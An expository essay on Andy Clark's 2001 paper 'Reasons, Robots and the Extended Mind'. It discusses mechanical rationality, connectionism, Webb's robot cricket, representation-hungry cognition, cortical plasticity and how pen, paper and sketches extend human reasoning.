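# Andy Clark's "Reasons, Robots and the Extended Mind" (2001): how brains and tools together make human reason

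## The paper and its question: how can a mechanism reason?

*Reasons, Robots and the Extended Mind*, published in the journal *Mind and Language* in April 2001, is a paper by the philosopher Andy Clark about human reason and how a physical thing could come to have it. Clark argues that the kind of reasoning that sets people apart from other animals comes from brains working with words, written symbols, tools and institutions, and that a good part of its machinery is therefore outside the skull.

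Clark wrote the paper in answer to the complaint that embodied, embedded cognitive science neglected reason. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers. By 2000, many of them were working on things that hardly anyone would call thinking, such as how an insect walks, how an animal ducks or how a robot follows a wall. Their approach is called embodied and embedded because it explains intelligent behaviour by the interplay of brain, body and surroundings. Critics objected that following a wall is very different from doing one's accounts. "Is this robbery or revelation?", Clark asks. It is robbery if the new work had quietly dropped reason from the list of things to explain, and revelation if it had shown that reason was never so different from ducking and wall-following. Clark, who belonged to the movement,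 thought the complaint was fair to one version of it but not to another.

### Reasoning by shape

The critics feared losing an explanation that already existed. In *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism* (1998), an essay for the *London Review of Books*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called Alan Turing's notion of "mechanical rationality" the most important thing that had happened in cognitive science. Clark takes up the phrase, which stands for the idea that a machine can reason by following formal rules.

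Clark explains the idea with Fodor's example of an umbrella. Someone believes that it is raining, wants to stay dry, and so picks up an umbrella. The belief and the desire cause the action, much as one domino topples the next, but they also make the action sensible. A blow on the head might cause a person to grab an umbrella too, but it would not be a reason to grab one. The puzzle is how a chain of physical causes in the head can reliably match what a person has reason to think and do.

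Here is how the classical account, the view of Turing and Fodor, solves it. Suppose that each thought is a sentence-like string of symbols in the head, and that the parts of the string match the parts of the thought. Let R be the string for "it is raining" and U the string for "I need an umbrella". The thought that if it is raining I need an umbrella then contains R and U again, joined by a symbol for "if". Now build a device with a single rule: whenever it holds a string of the shape "if X then Y", and also holds X, it writes down Y. Give it R and "if R then U", and it writes U. The device has no idea what rain is. It only matches shapes. And yet if the strings it began with are true, the string it ends with is true as well, whatever R and U happen to stand for. (Getting from beliefs and wants to an action takes further rules, but they work by shape in the same way.)

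Fodor gives an even simpler example. "John swims and Mary drinks" is true only if both halves are true, and one can tell this without knowing anything about John, Mary or swimming. Turing saw that a machine can carry out any inference that depends on form in this way. His model, the Turing machine, is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols according to a fixed table of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* presents this as an explanation of how rationality is mechanically possible, since physical laws move the symbols and well-chosen rules keep the moves consistent with what the symbols mean.

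The account also helps explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. If thoughts have parts, the second thought uses the same symbols in a different order. Some philosophers object that if the shapes of the symbols are enough to cause behavior, their meaning seems to have no effect. Yet it surely matters to where I walk that my intention is about the grocery and not the post office. Fodor worked hard on this problem, but many of his colleagues were not satisfied.

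Clark notes, though, that Fodor put a limit on the idea. Fodor held that computations of Turing's kind explain "some, at least" of what makes minds rational. He was cautious because the rules of such computations are local, applying only to the string at hand, while much everyday reasoning depends on a wider set of beliefs. If the pavement is wet, it may have rained, a pipe may have burst, or someone may have been washing a car. The best explanation depends on what else one believes, and any other belief might turn out to matter. Fodor points out that simplicity and relevance are, as far as anyone knows, properties of whole systems of belief rather than single sentences, and he saw no reason to think that a machine could read them off the sentences' shapes. He was the most prominent defender of what was then the best explanation of reason, and he admitted that he had no idea how to fill this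 large gap in it.

### The cat and the branch

Connectionism, a rival view since the 1980s, holds that thinking is pattern completion by networks of simple units working in parallel. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, weighting each signal by the strength of the connection it arrives on. If the incoming signals are a₁, a₂ and so on, and the strengths are w₁, w₂ and so on, the unit's activity is f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …), where f is some fixed function. Learning makes small changes to the strengths, which bring the network's output closer to the right one. Whatever the network has learned is spread across all its connections. It contains no list of sentences, and nobody writes in a rule of inference.

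Clark's example is a cat that looks at a branch and then jumps or stays where it is. The cat's judgement rests on evidence and can be right or wrong, so it is natural enough to call it an inference, but few people would suppose that the cat runs through premises. A connectionist would say that the sight of the branch sets up a pattern of activity, that connections shaped by experience with earlier branches fill in the rest of the pattern, and that the completed pattern determines what the cat does. Clark contrasts inferences that one can lay out in sentences, such as the one about the umbrella, with inferences that are skills, such as the cat's. People have plenty of these skills too; a driver who judges a gap in the traffic would struggle to state the premises.

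The contrast is between kinds of inference, not between kinds of machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out that a network can implement a Turing-style machine and a digital computer can simulate a network. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn used the first point in 1988. They argued that a network could account for the orderly relations among thoughts (John loves Mary, Mary loves John) only by implementing a classical system, in which case connectionism would be a theory of the brain's wiring and not a rival to theirs. Connectionists have disputed this ever since. Engineers have meanwhile trained far larger networks that write fluent text, so no one can now claim that networks as such can do only what the cat does. How well these networks model human minds is still controversial.

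Clark has to explain how people reason if their brains mostly complete patterns. Such a brain could easily recognize a cat, but it is harder to see how it could decide to take an umbrella because it might rain, and harder still how it could work through a long proof or a tax return. One could follow Fodor and Pylyshyn and place a symbol-processing machine inside the network. Clark looks instead to the public symbols of writing and speech.

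### What "reason" means here

Clark's paper is about how people actually reason and what makes them able to do it. Clark sets aside how they ought to reason, so the paper doesn't contribute to decision theory, the study of which option is best for someone with given beliefs and values. Clark's use of "rational" is therefore more modest than the usual one, which implies praise. Fodor, for example, calls rationality "a normative notion", like truth, beauty and virtue, and thinks the great merit of Turing's idea is that it made a science out of one of these.

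I doubt anyone can set the question aside completely, because we need some standard to distinguish reasoning from one thing merely reminding a person of another.

The classical account includes a standard for good reasoning, since its rules lead from truths to truths. An account based on skills and tools has to take its standard from elsewhere, and Clark mostly relies on examples that any reader would recognise as good thinking, such as a sound argument or a correct sum.

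### From *Being There* to Otto's notebook

Clark drew on two earlier pieces of work to approach the question. The first, *Being There* (1997), surveys embodied, embedded cognitive science, from the way cockroaches move to the uses of language, and is the source of most of the robotics in the 2001 paper. Its central notion is scaffolding, by which Clark means structure in the surroundings that people and animals exploit, and often build, to solve problems they otherwise couldn't. One of the book's examples is writing an academic paper. The author rereads old notes, scribbles in the margins, shuffles pages, makes a fresh outline and reacts to it. The finished argument comes out of this whole process and was not already complete in the author's head.

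Markets are a stranger example. C. A. Hooker, one of four reviewers in a 1998 symposium on *Being There*, highlights the research Clark cites on economic behaviour. Individuals come close to textbook economic rationality only inside institutions designed for the purpose. Traders who follow very simple, "mindless" rules can account for more than 70 per cent of a market's efficiency, so much of the cleverness is in the market's rules.

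In the same symposium Clark summed up the book's view that advanced thought is "deeply continuous" with the basic coupling of organism and environment. In 2001 Clark still holds that human brains are biologically continuous with those of other animals, but now also stresses "an equally deep cognitive discontinuity" in what people can do. The book already discussed scaffolding, so the change is mostly in what Clark thought needed explaining.

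The other earlier work is *The Extended Mind* (1998), which Clark wrote with the philosopher David Chalmers. (Chalmers recalls in the foreword to Clark's later book *Supersizing the Mind* that they wrote it in 1995.) The paper begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind but only about 300 on the screen, even including the time to choose the button. They also had evidence that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not just to put it in place, which saves them from having to turn it in the mind.

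Clark and Chalmers draw a principle of parity from such cases. Under this principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would not hesitate to call it that if it happened inside the head.

Their best-known case applies this to belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street too. Everyone agrees that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. They see no need to say that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, since nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They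 limit the claim to records used as Otto uses his notebook. He seldom acts without it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and he wrote the entry because he had accepted the information (though they are not sure that this last condition is necessary).

Gerard O'Brien, another reviewer in the symposium, thought that Clark of all people should not accept the comparison between Otto's notebook and Inga's memory. A connectionist network stores everything it remembers across the same connections, and all of it affects every response. A notebook entry does nothing until someone reads it, and then it acts separately from the other entries. So if connectionists are right about memory, the two are not much alike. Clark replied that the likeness need hold only at the level of everyday explanation, where we want to know why Otto walked to 53rd Street. He preferred a second reply, that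 likeness had never been the main point, because external aids matter most where they do what brains do badly, and the combined system gets its power from that difference.

O'Brien seems to me right about the mechanics of memory, and Clark's preferred reply gives up some ground.

This reply shows why a notebook might be worth having, but not that the notebook is part of anyone's mind. Still, it is the reply that leads to the 2001 paper. Otto's notebook only makes up for something he has lost, and lets him do roughly what Inga does without one. Clark and Chalmers were asking where his beliefs are. They touch only near the end on the separate question of whether anyone could reason as people do without such aids. There they suggest that the intellectual explosion in recent evolutionary time may owe as much to language, as an extension of thought, as to any change in the brain itself.

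In 2001 Clark turns that suggestion into an argument about reason. Human brains are much like those of other animals, good at completing patterns and guiding action. Clark rejects what he calls biological cognitive incrementalism, the doctrine that small improvements to these abilities lead directly to human reason. He attributes the difference between human and animal thought to a long series of partnerships between brains and external symbols and tools, in which each generation learns to think with the aids it inherits and uses them to make better ones. Explaining human reason therefore means explaining how the whole partnership works, and Clark finds no inner reasoner at its centre that the other parts merely serve.

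## Is human reason a few small steps from insect behaviour?

Clark disputes the claim of biological cognitive incrementalism that small improvements to simple behaviour, such as turning towards a sound, lead *directly* to human reason. Nobody in this debate doubts that human brains evolved through small changes. But a small change to a brain can have a large, indirect effect on thought if it lets the brain use something outside itself.

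Incrementalism is also different from the claim that life and mind share one basic organisation, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith named "strong continuity" in 1994. Oest's *Life–Mind Continuity* quotes him as saying that the properties characteristic of mind are "an enriched version" of those fundamental to life in general. Clark gave another version in the textbook *Mindware* (2001), where strong continuity would be true if the concepts that explain living things, such as self-organisation, also turned out to be central to explaining minds. Oest points out that neither version follows from the other, since two things can fall under the same concept without one being a richer form of the other. Both versions concern what life and mind have in common, not how people came to do algebra. Someone could accept that a bacterium and a mathematician are both self-organising systems and still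 think that people could not do mathematics until they had notation.

### The robot cricket

Incrementalists have good reason to start with insects, because an insect can do a surprising amount with very little. Clark's example is the female cricket, which finds a male by walking towards his song. The roboticist Barbara Webb built robots that do the same. She made the first out of Lego, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*.

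A cricket has an ear on each front leg. The ears are only 1 to 2 cm apart, while the male's song has a wavelength of 6 to 7 cm, so the song is about equally loud on both sides and simply comparing loudness would be of little use. But an air-filled tube connects the two eardrums to each other and to openings on the sides of the body, so sound reaches each eardrum directly from outside and, a little later, from inside through the tube. Each eardrum moves according to the difference in pressure between its two faces.

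In *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour* (2009), Webb and Reeve describe a simplified electronic version. Two microphones sit 18 mm apart, and a circuit delays each signal by 53 microseconds before subtracting it from the other. That delay is a quarter of a cycle of the 4.7 kHz song, and about the time sound takes to travel 18 mm. Suppose the male sings from directly to the left.

- The sound reaches the left microphone at once and the right one 53 microseconds later.
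- On the left, the circuit subtracts the right-hand signal, which is now 106 microseconds late, or half a cycle. Peaks line up with troughs, and the subtraction doubles the signal: sin(ωt) − sin(ωt − π) = 2 sin(ωt).
- On the right, the direct signal and the delayed signal from the left are both 53 microseconds late. They are in step, so the subtraction leaves nothing.
- The left side is stronger, and the robot turns left.

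If the male is straight ahead, the signals on the two sides are equal and the robot keeps going. At twice the pitch, a delay of 106 microseconds is a whole cycle, so the signal on the left cancels too, and the robot can't tell that a song is coming from the left. The ears therefore filter sounds by pitch as a by-product of finding their direction. When Webb and Reeve played two songs of different pitch at once, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kHz, although it had no separate mechanism for choosing between them.

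In Webb's earlier robots, the more strongly stimulated side responded sooner to each burst of sound, and the robot turned towards whichever side responded first. This also made the robot somewhat selective about rhythm, because bursts that came too fast ran together and bursts that came too slowly gave it few chances to turn. Clark concluded that the cricket need not tell its own species' song from others, because other sounds do not produce the turn.

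Clark discusses Webb's cricket alongside Rodney Brooks's robots. Brooks built his robots in layers, each linking sensing to action for one task, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. The robots moved around real rooms without a central planner or a detailed inner map.

Research on live crickets has since confirmed part of what Clark said. Hedwig and Poulet, in *Complex auditory behaviour emerges from simple reactive steering* (2004), measured how females on a freely turning ball steer towards sounds. If the pulses of a song come alternately from left and right, the female steers left and right to follow them. Hedwig reports in *Sequential Filtering Processes Shape Feature Detection in Crickets* (2016) that each turn begins only 55 to 60 milliseconds after the pulse. Recognising a rhythm takes at least two pulses, so the turn must be a reflex that starts without the cricket first recognising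 the song.

The size of the turn, by contrast, depends on what the female has heard. Poulet and Hedwig (2005), in *Auditory orientation in crickets*, found that females make small turns towards any sound. Once a female hears the male's song, her turns become larger within 2 to 5 seconds, and for a while she steers even towards unattractive sounds that the experimenters mix into it. Some part of the cricket must therefore distinguish the song from other sounds. Schöneich, Kostarakos and Hedwig (2015), in *An auditory feature detection circuit for sound pattern recognition*, traced this to five neurons in the female's brain.

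The circuit compares each pulse with the one before. One path carries the response to a pulse straight to a detector neuron. On the other path, the pulse suppresses a neuron. When the pulse ends, this neuron rebounds and passes on a delayed signal that peaks about 40 milliseconds later. In a male's song the next pulse arrives at that moment, so the two signals add up and the detector responds more than twice as strongly. A further neuron, which does not fire for a single pulse, then fires. Hedwig notes that a female does not approach the song if the nerve connections to her brain have been cut.

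The earlier robot turned towards whichever side responded first. Live crickets also failed to fit this design, because giving the sound on one side a slight head start did not make them turn that way. Webb and Reeve therefore changed the robot. In the new version, a fast path runs from the ears to the motors, but a "gate" blocks it until a separate process recognises the song and opens the gate. This robot reproduces most of what crickets do on a treadmill. In an open arena, however, it moves in smooth curves, whereas crickets walk in fairly straight stretches with pauses and sharp turns.

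Clark was right that the structure of the cricket's ears handles pitch and that the cricket does not wait to recognise the song before turning, but wrong to think that it has no need to discriminate the song. The cricket has a recogniser, separate from the part that finds the direction. This is a more conventional division of labour than admirers of the robot cricket had expected, though the recogniser needs very few resources. The correction does little to weaken Clark's wider argument, because the recogniser depends on the song just as much as the turning does. It carries a trace of one pulse over to the next, and the readiness to make large turns fades within seconds of the song's end, so neither would allow a cricket to think about a male that is not singing.

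### Thinking about what is not there

Most people can work out how many windows their flat has when they are far from home, often by going through the rooms in their heads. In 1994, Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio called such tasks "representation-hungry". An internal representation here is an inner state that stands in for something and can guide behaviour even when that thing is absent. A task is representation-hungry if it is hard to see how anyone could do it without such states. Clark uses these tasks to argue against incrementalism.

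1. Solutions like the cricket's work because the thing that matters is present and keeps affecting the animal.
2. People also reason about things that are not affecting them at the time, such as a distant flat, next year's holiday or a house that nobody ever built. They group things by abstract properties too, such as belonging to the Pope, that have no look or sound in common.
3. Something must keep this thinking on track. Since the thing itself cannot do so, the obvious candidate is an inner state that stands in for it.
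4. Getting better at responding to what is present does not, by itself, supply such inner states.

So we can't assume that repeatedly improving solutions like the cricket's would lead to human reason. Clark says this argument shifts the burden of proof to the incrementalist but is not conclusive.

The argument seems to support that claim and nothing stronger. Inner stand-ins could have evolved by small steps, and other animals appear to have them. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson showed that scrub jays, which hide food for later, choose where to search according to what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. They do this without external tools such as notebooks. The argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain human reason with cricket-like methods alone, but it leaves open whether human reason needs tools.

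Julian Kiverstein and Erik Rietveld reject the third premise in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* (2018). They defend an "ecological-enactive" account, on which thinking is something a living creature does in skilled dealings with its surroundings, without ever using inner stand-ins. They rely on affordances, which are possibilities for action that the surroundings offer to a creature with the right skills, as a chair offers a person somewhere to sit. Someone who has to catch the 17.30 train home is dealing with a train that is not there yet, but does so by glancing at a watch, leaving the office on time, locking the door and taking the usual route to the station. Each step responds to something present, and the steps fit together because the person has learned to take part in a world of clocks and timetables.

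This is convincing for the train, where the surroundings supply a cue at every stage, but the windows are harder to explain this way. Kiverstein and Rietveld discuss a very similar case from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who pictures his childhood home in New Jersey, down to the Jimi Hendrix poster on the bedroom wall. They suggest that Shapiro re-enacts what he used to do when he saw the house. On their view, seeing means being ready to act on what is there, and involves no stand-ins. When Shapiro remembers the house, he goes into the same states of readiness without the house being there and without moving, which is a sort of pretending. They argue that if the original activity involved no stand-ins, repeating it does not create any.

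The last step is doubtful. Suppose someone goes round the flat in this way and counts seven windows when there are eight. The flat is miles away, so whatever produced the seven is in the person now, and it is there because of how the flat once looked. It guides the counting in the flat's absence, and it can be wrong about the flat. Kiverstein and Rietveld define a representation as a state that stands in for something absent and can be wrong about it, so it is hard to see why the re-enacted readiness should not count as one. They reply that the relevant structure is in the relation between a person's readiness and the surroundings rather than in a model in the head, but those surroundings are out of reach during the counting.

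They make the fourth premise look weaker. If remembering a room reuses the abilities used in seeing it, then inner stand-ins may be a fairly short step from perception, and they need not resemble sentences or pictures. That helps the incrementalist with the windows example. It helps much less with abstract thought, which Kiverstein and Rietveld discuss only briefly and explain by appeal to the language that adults use around a child. On that point they are closer to Clark than to anyone who expects small improvements in the brain alone to explain human reason.

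Clark accepts much of the research on simple solutions, for humans as well as insects. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues had collected "fast and frugal heuristics", rules of thumb that use little information and do well in the right surroundings. For example, a person asked which of two cities is larger, who has heard of only one, can pick that one and will often be right. Petracca (2021), in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*, explains that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky judged people by the rules of logic and probability and saw such shortcuts as a threat to rationality, while Gigerenzer considers a rule rational if it fits the environment in which people use it. Clark agrees that much everyday thinking works like this, but even a complete list of such rules would not explain how anybody proves a theorem.

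### A small change in the brain

Clark's own explanation starts from bootstrapping, in which people use the tools they have to make better ones. Numerals make written accounts possible, written accounts make larger enterprises possible, and the people who run those enterprises need better arithmetic. This explains why human abilities could grow so quickly while brains hardly changed, but not why only humans got started. Chimpanzees have presumably fished for termites with sticks for a very long time, yet the sticks have not led them to anything like numerals. If the reason is that chimpanzees lacked the earlier tools, we still need to explain why only humans developed those.

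So Clark still needs a biological difference, though it can be small. He suggests that humans have a more plastic cortex (one that experience can reshape more) and a longer childhood in which this reshaping can happen. Such a brain does not need to contain the machinery of advanced reason at birth, because it can develop around the words, symbols and tools it finds, which supply what it lacks. Clark therefore calls humans "natural-born cyborgs", meaning that they are by nature ready to form blends of organism and machine, with a pencil as much as with an implant.

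For his view that the brain is plastic, Clark relied on Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, whose paper *The neural basis of cognitive development* (1997) argued that experience helps to build the cortex. On their account, activity from the senses guides the growth of new connections, so a child's brain gains new abilities to represent things as it learns, rather than just adjusting or pruning a structure that the genes have laid down. Clark also cited experiments that moved tissue from the developing visual cortex into the touch area of newborn rats' brains. The tissue developed the clusters of cells, one for each whisker, that are normal in that area. The development of a patch of cortex evidently depends a great deal on the signals it receives.

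But the transplants were done in rats, and if rat cortex is so adaptable yet rats still do no arithmetic, such adaptability cannot be what sets human reason apart. Clark needs human cortex to be *more* plastic than that of our relatives, which neither the transplants nor a general theory of cortical growth could show.

In 2015, Gómez-Robles and colleagues directly compared humans and chimpanzees in *Relaxed genetic control of cortical organization in human brains*. They estimated the heritability of brain size and cortical layout, meaning the share of the differences among individuals that genetic differences account for. A feature is highly heritable if relatives resemble each other closely in it, and more closely the more genes they share. According to GW Today's *Human Brains Evolved to Be More Responsive to Environment*, the sample was 218 human brains, from twins and other siblings,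 and 206 chimpanzee brains. Brain size was highly heritable in both species. The layout of the cortex was highly heritable in chimpanzees but much less so in humans, above all in the association areas, which combine information from different senses and support much of complex thought.

Clark would have predicted this, and it is better evidence than anything available in 2001, but it is still indirect. Heritability is a ratio, so it also falls when individuals grow up in more varied conditions, and human lives probably vary more than those of captive chimpanzees. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since we would then expect human brain size to be less heritable too. The researchers also measured the large-scale shape of the brain. In Pacific Standard's *The Unique Flexibility of the Human Brain*, Aida Gómez-Robles says that one can "infer" from this that the environment also shapes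 the brain's circuits and eventually behaviour. The inference is reasonable, but the researchers didn't measure circuits or reasoning.

The evidence on childhood is weaker. Human babies are born with slightly less than a quarter of their adult brain size, while the usual estimate for chimpanzees is 35 to 40 per cent. The human figure is the lowest among the primates that Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) examined in *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*. Using data from 140 species of mammals, they found that it is low mainly because of how much the human brain grows after birth. This contradicts the common view that evolution moved human birth to an earlier stage of brain development so that experience could have more influence. Only a few steps of brain development had moved from before birth to after it, mostly steps in the insulation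 of nerve fibres, and the researchers describe a link between these and plasticity as possible. Bears are also born with a very small part of their adult brain size, so a brain that grows mostly after birth is clearly not enough for human reason. Clark's argument depends on a long period in which children are protected and taught, and brain size at birth is at best a rough guide to that.

### Or a special ability?

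In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor suggested something quite different, that people are special because they are aware of the contents of their own thoughts. Someone who knows what she believes, and knows that beliefs can be false, can take steps to get true ones. For example, she can set up an experiment so that her resulting belief depends on the facts. On this view, people invented laboratories because they could already think about their thinking.

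Clark would reverse the order. In *Magic Words* (1998) he argued that putting a thought into words makes it an object one can inspect and criticise, so awareness of one's own thoughts may itself be a product of language. Fodor could answer that words are no help to a creature that has no thoughts to express. He would be right, but a creature can have a thought without being aware of it, and language might well provide that awareness. Neither had evidence to settle whether language or awareness of one's own thoughts came first.

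The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli offer a more detailed rival account in *Darwin's mistake* (2008). Like Clark, they see a deep divide between human and animal minds, but they locate its source in the brain. They argue that other animals can learn relations they can perceive, such as one thing being larger than another, but only humans can compare relations by the roles that things play in them. Humans can see, for example, that a captain is to a ship as a head teacher is to a school, although ships and schools look nothing alike. They think this gap shows up in nearly every area of thought and is too deep for language or culture alone to explain. Deaf children with no conventional language to learn from invent gesture systems with their own structure, whereas apes trained with symbols for years remain far behind human children.

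The deaf children are an imperfect test, since they grow up among people who talk, count and make things. The apes are a harder case for Clark, because their trainers gave them symbols and no long run of bootstrapping followed. Clark can answer that ape brains are less plastic, and that Clark's account already requires some difference in the brain. But plasticity is only a readiness to change, so it does not explain what a child sees in a row of numerals that an ape does not. If children see relations there, as Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli would say, the biological change could still have been small, and people could still need numerals to do sums. But an ability that matters a great deal to reasoning would then have been in the brain before people had the tools.

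## What pen, paper and sketchpad add to a brain

A child who sees relations in a row of numerals still has to learn what to do with them, usually with a pencil. Clark uses the term "cognitive technology" for external aids to thought, including pencils, paper, numerals, charts, sketchpads and software. He claims that these aids make new operations possible, which a brain would not gain just by remembering more. They also serve as extra memory, and Otto's notebook is little more than that.

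Few people can see the answer to 67 × 9 at a glance, as they can with 2 × 3. On paper, they write the 9 under the 7, recall that 9 × 7 is 63, write 3 and carry 6. Then they recall that 9 × 6 is 54, add the carried 6 to get 60, and write 60 to the left of the 3, which gives 603. Each step relies on recognizing a familiar pattern, which Clark thinks brains are good at, and the marks on the paper show which step comes next.

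Clark took this idea from David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to found modern connectionism. In 1986 they asked how people can do logic or science if their brains settle into patterns rather than apply rules. They pointed out that people can't see the answer to 343 × 822 just by looking at it, but can learn to see that a 6 goes under the 3 and the 2. Writing the 6 changes the page, and the changed page prompts the next step. They suspected that people process symbols mainly in this way.

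In pen-and-paper multiplication, the notation matters as well as the storage, even if all the multiplying happens in the head. A Roman who wrote down LXVII and IX had as much external memory as a schoolchild who writes 67 and 9, but could not have used the schoolchild's method. That method works because the place of each digit shows whether it counts units, tens or hundreds. Roman accountants used counting boards, which have columns.

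### The duck and the rabbit

Clark's other main example is sketching. An artist draws something rough, looks at it, notices a shape she hadn't planned and draws again. She needs the sketchpad because she can't inspect a mental image as freely as a drawing.

Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tested this in 1985 with the duck/rabbit, a line drawing in which the duck's bill doubles as the rabbit's ears. Fifteen people first practised with other ambiguous figures. They then looked at the duck/rabbit for five seconds, long enough to memorise it but not to find both animals. All fifteen failed to find the other animal in their mental picture, even with hints about where to look. They then drew the figure from memory, and all fifteen found the second animal in their drawings (Reisberg and Chambers, 1986, *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions*).

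They had clearly remembered the shape well enough. Reisberg and Chambers conclude that a mental image comes already interpreted, whereas a drawing is a set of lines that one can look at afresh. In a later experiment that fits this conclusion, they showed fifteen people an outline of Texas lying on its side, without saying what it was, and asked them to turn the image upright in their minds. None recognised it, though eight did once they had drawn it. Another fifteen were told instead to think of the left side of the shape as its top, and seven of them recognised Texas in the image.

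The right instruction also helps people reverse a mental image of the duck/rabbit. Peterson, Kihlstrom and colleagues (1992), in *Mental images can be ambiguous*, found that people can reverse such images, particularly if someone suggests a change of orientation. Brandimonte and Gerbino (1993), in *Mental image reversal and verbal recoding*, report an experiment by Ira Hyman and Ulric Neisser in which 11 of 20 people succeeded when told to treat the back of the animal's head as the front of another animal's head. In Brandimonte and Gerbino's own experiments, people who repeated "la-la" while looking at the figure, which makes it hard to name things silently, reversed the image more often. This is awkward for Clark, who considers words the most important cognitive technology, because here they seem to have made thought less flexible.

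In most of the studies that found reversals, people had seen examples of ambiguous figures beforehand, so some may have spotted the second animal while they were still looking at the picture. Fred Mast and Stephen Kosslyn avoided this problem in 2002, and 16 of their 36 participants succeeded, but the participants had fragments of the picture in front of them. Kamermans, Pouw and colleagues (2017), in *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues*, removed the fragments. Their participants studied each figure for 30 seconds and learned only afterwards that it had a second reading. They then closed their eyes and turned the image upside down in their minds, and 11 of 36 found a new animal.

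People can reinterpret a mental image, so the duck/rabbit no longer shows that they need paper to do it. It is still much harder without paper. Success rates in imagery range from about a third to a little over half, even when people know there is something to find and have some idea how to look, though the studies used different figures and hints. According to the subtitle of *Creative Discovery in Imagery and Perception* (Verstijnen et al., 1998), combining parts is "relatively easy" but "restructuring takes a sketch". The hints also matter for Clark's argument, because an experimenter who says which way to turn the figure already knows about the rabbit. An artist alone with a half-formed idea has no such adviser, but by drawing she can find a reading that nobody has told her to look for. That is enough for Clark if his claim is about what paper makes easy rather than what is impossible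 without it.

### Does the skill move into the head?

With enough practice, some people can do 67 × 9 without paper. Learning to do in the head what one first did with an external aid is called internalisation, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett emphasised it. In his view, people acquire new habits from culture, above all the habit of talking to themselves, and these habits make a brain that works in parallel behave rather like a machine that takes one step at a time.

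Clark puts more weight on dovetailing, in which the brain learns only its own part of a skill and tools supply the rest. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described many cases of this aboard a US Navy ship. To find the ship's speed, a navigator can measure how many yards it covers in three minutes and drop the last two digits, so 1,500 yards means 15 knots. The rule works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so converting to knots means multiplying by 20 and dividing by 2,000, which is the same as dividing by 100. Someone built this arithmetic into the choice of units and interval, so the navigator can read off the speed without knowing why the rule works.

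Clark calls his difference from Dennett one of emphasis. That seems fair as a description of their theories, since neither denies that both kinds of learning happen. For any particular skill, however, removing the tool should help show which kind took place. The person should keep most of the skill if they have internalised it, but lose most of it if brain and tool have only dovetailed.

Rumelhart and his colleagues leaned towards internalisation. They thought that people who multiply in their heads imagine doing it on paper, and that people who solve a logic puzzle in their heads may be imagining circles they could have drawn. The duck/rabbit experiments suggest a limit to this. Imagined paper may be good enough for carrying a 6, when we know what each mark means, but it is a poor substitute for real paper when we make a mark to find out what else it could be.

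### A machine modelled on a clerk

When Turing described his machine in 1936, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing pictured this person working on squared paper, taking in only a few symbols at a time and making one small change at each step. Each step depends on the symbols in view and on the person's "state of mind", which is one of a finite number. In the machine, a tape replaces the paper and a table of instructions replaces the states of mind.

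The Turing machine was therefore originally a description of a person working with written symbols. Hutchins argued that cognitive scientists later treated this whole system, including the paper, as if it were inside the head. If we put the paper back outside the head, we can reconcile the two rival theories. The classical account fits the larger system of person and paper, where strings of symbols change according to rules, while connectionism fits the brain, which recognises the symbols and responds as it has learned to.

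The history of Turing's model does not refute inner symbols, though the argument is attractive. People came to understand the heart by comparing it to a pump, and the heart does pump blood. Turing's model could have started with a clerk and still be true of the clerk's brain. Fodor's case also did not rest only on sums and proofs. The argument about John loving Mary and Mary loving John applies equally to people who have never seen writing.

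People's ability to do arithmetic by rule doesn't show that they have a rule-following machine in their heads, because much of the rule-governed sequence may be on the page.

In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Lampinen (2026) gives a separate answer to Fodor's other argument: people are less orderly thinkers than Fodor and Pylyshyn supposed. When experimenters teach adults something new, the adults' answers may agree with the systematic rule only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. In one of Lampinen's own experiments, people worked through examples from group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. This is good evidence that formal reasoning is hard for people, but it is weaker evidence against Fodor's argument in the case of John and Mary, which nobody finds difficult.

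Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, takes a different approach to Fodor's argument that nobody could learn a natural language without already having an inner one to think in. Language models, which are networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, reason in English without having started with an inner language. This shows that a machine can learn a natural language without already having an inner one. Fodor's defenders can no longer argue that there is no other way to learn, but they can still say that these networks build something like a classical system inside themselves as they learn, or that people do it differently.

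Clark's side has to make a concession too if a person can multiply by imagining written numerals, because some inner states would then work like symbols, and the brain would be more than a pattern-completer that uses paper. But these symbols are learned at school and are probably few and fragile, whereas Fodor's were supposed to be innate and to carry nearly all thought.

### Good at Frisbee, bad at logic

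Clark described brains and connectionist networks as "good at Frisbee, bad at logic". That description fitted the networks of the 1990s well but is now badly out of date. General-purpose language models have found a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, an algebra problem open for almost 90 years, and disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open for about 80.

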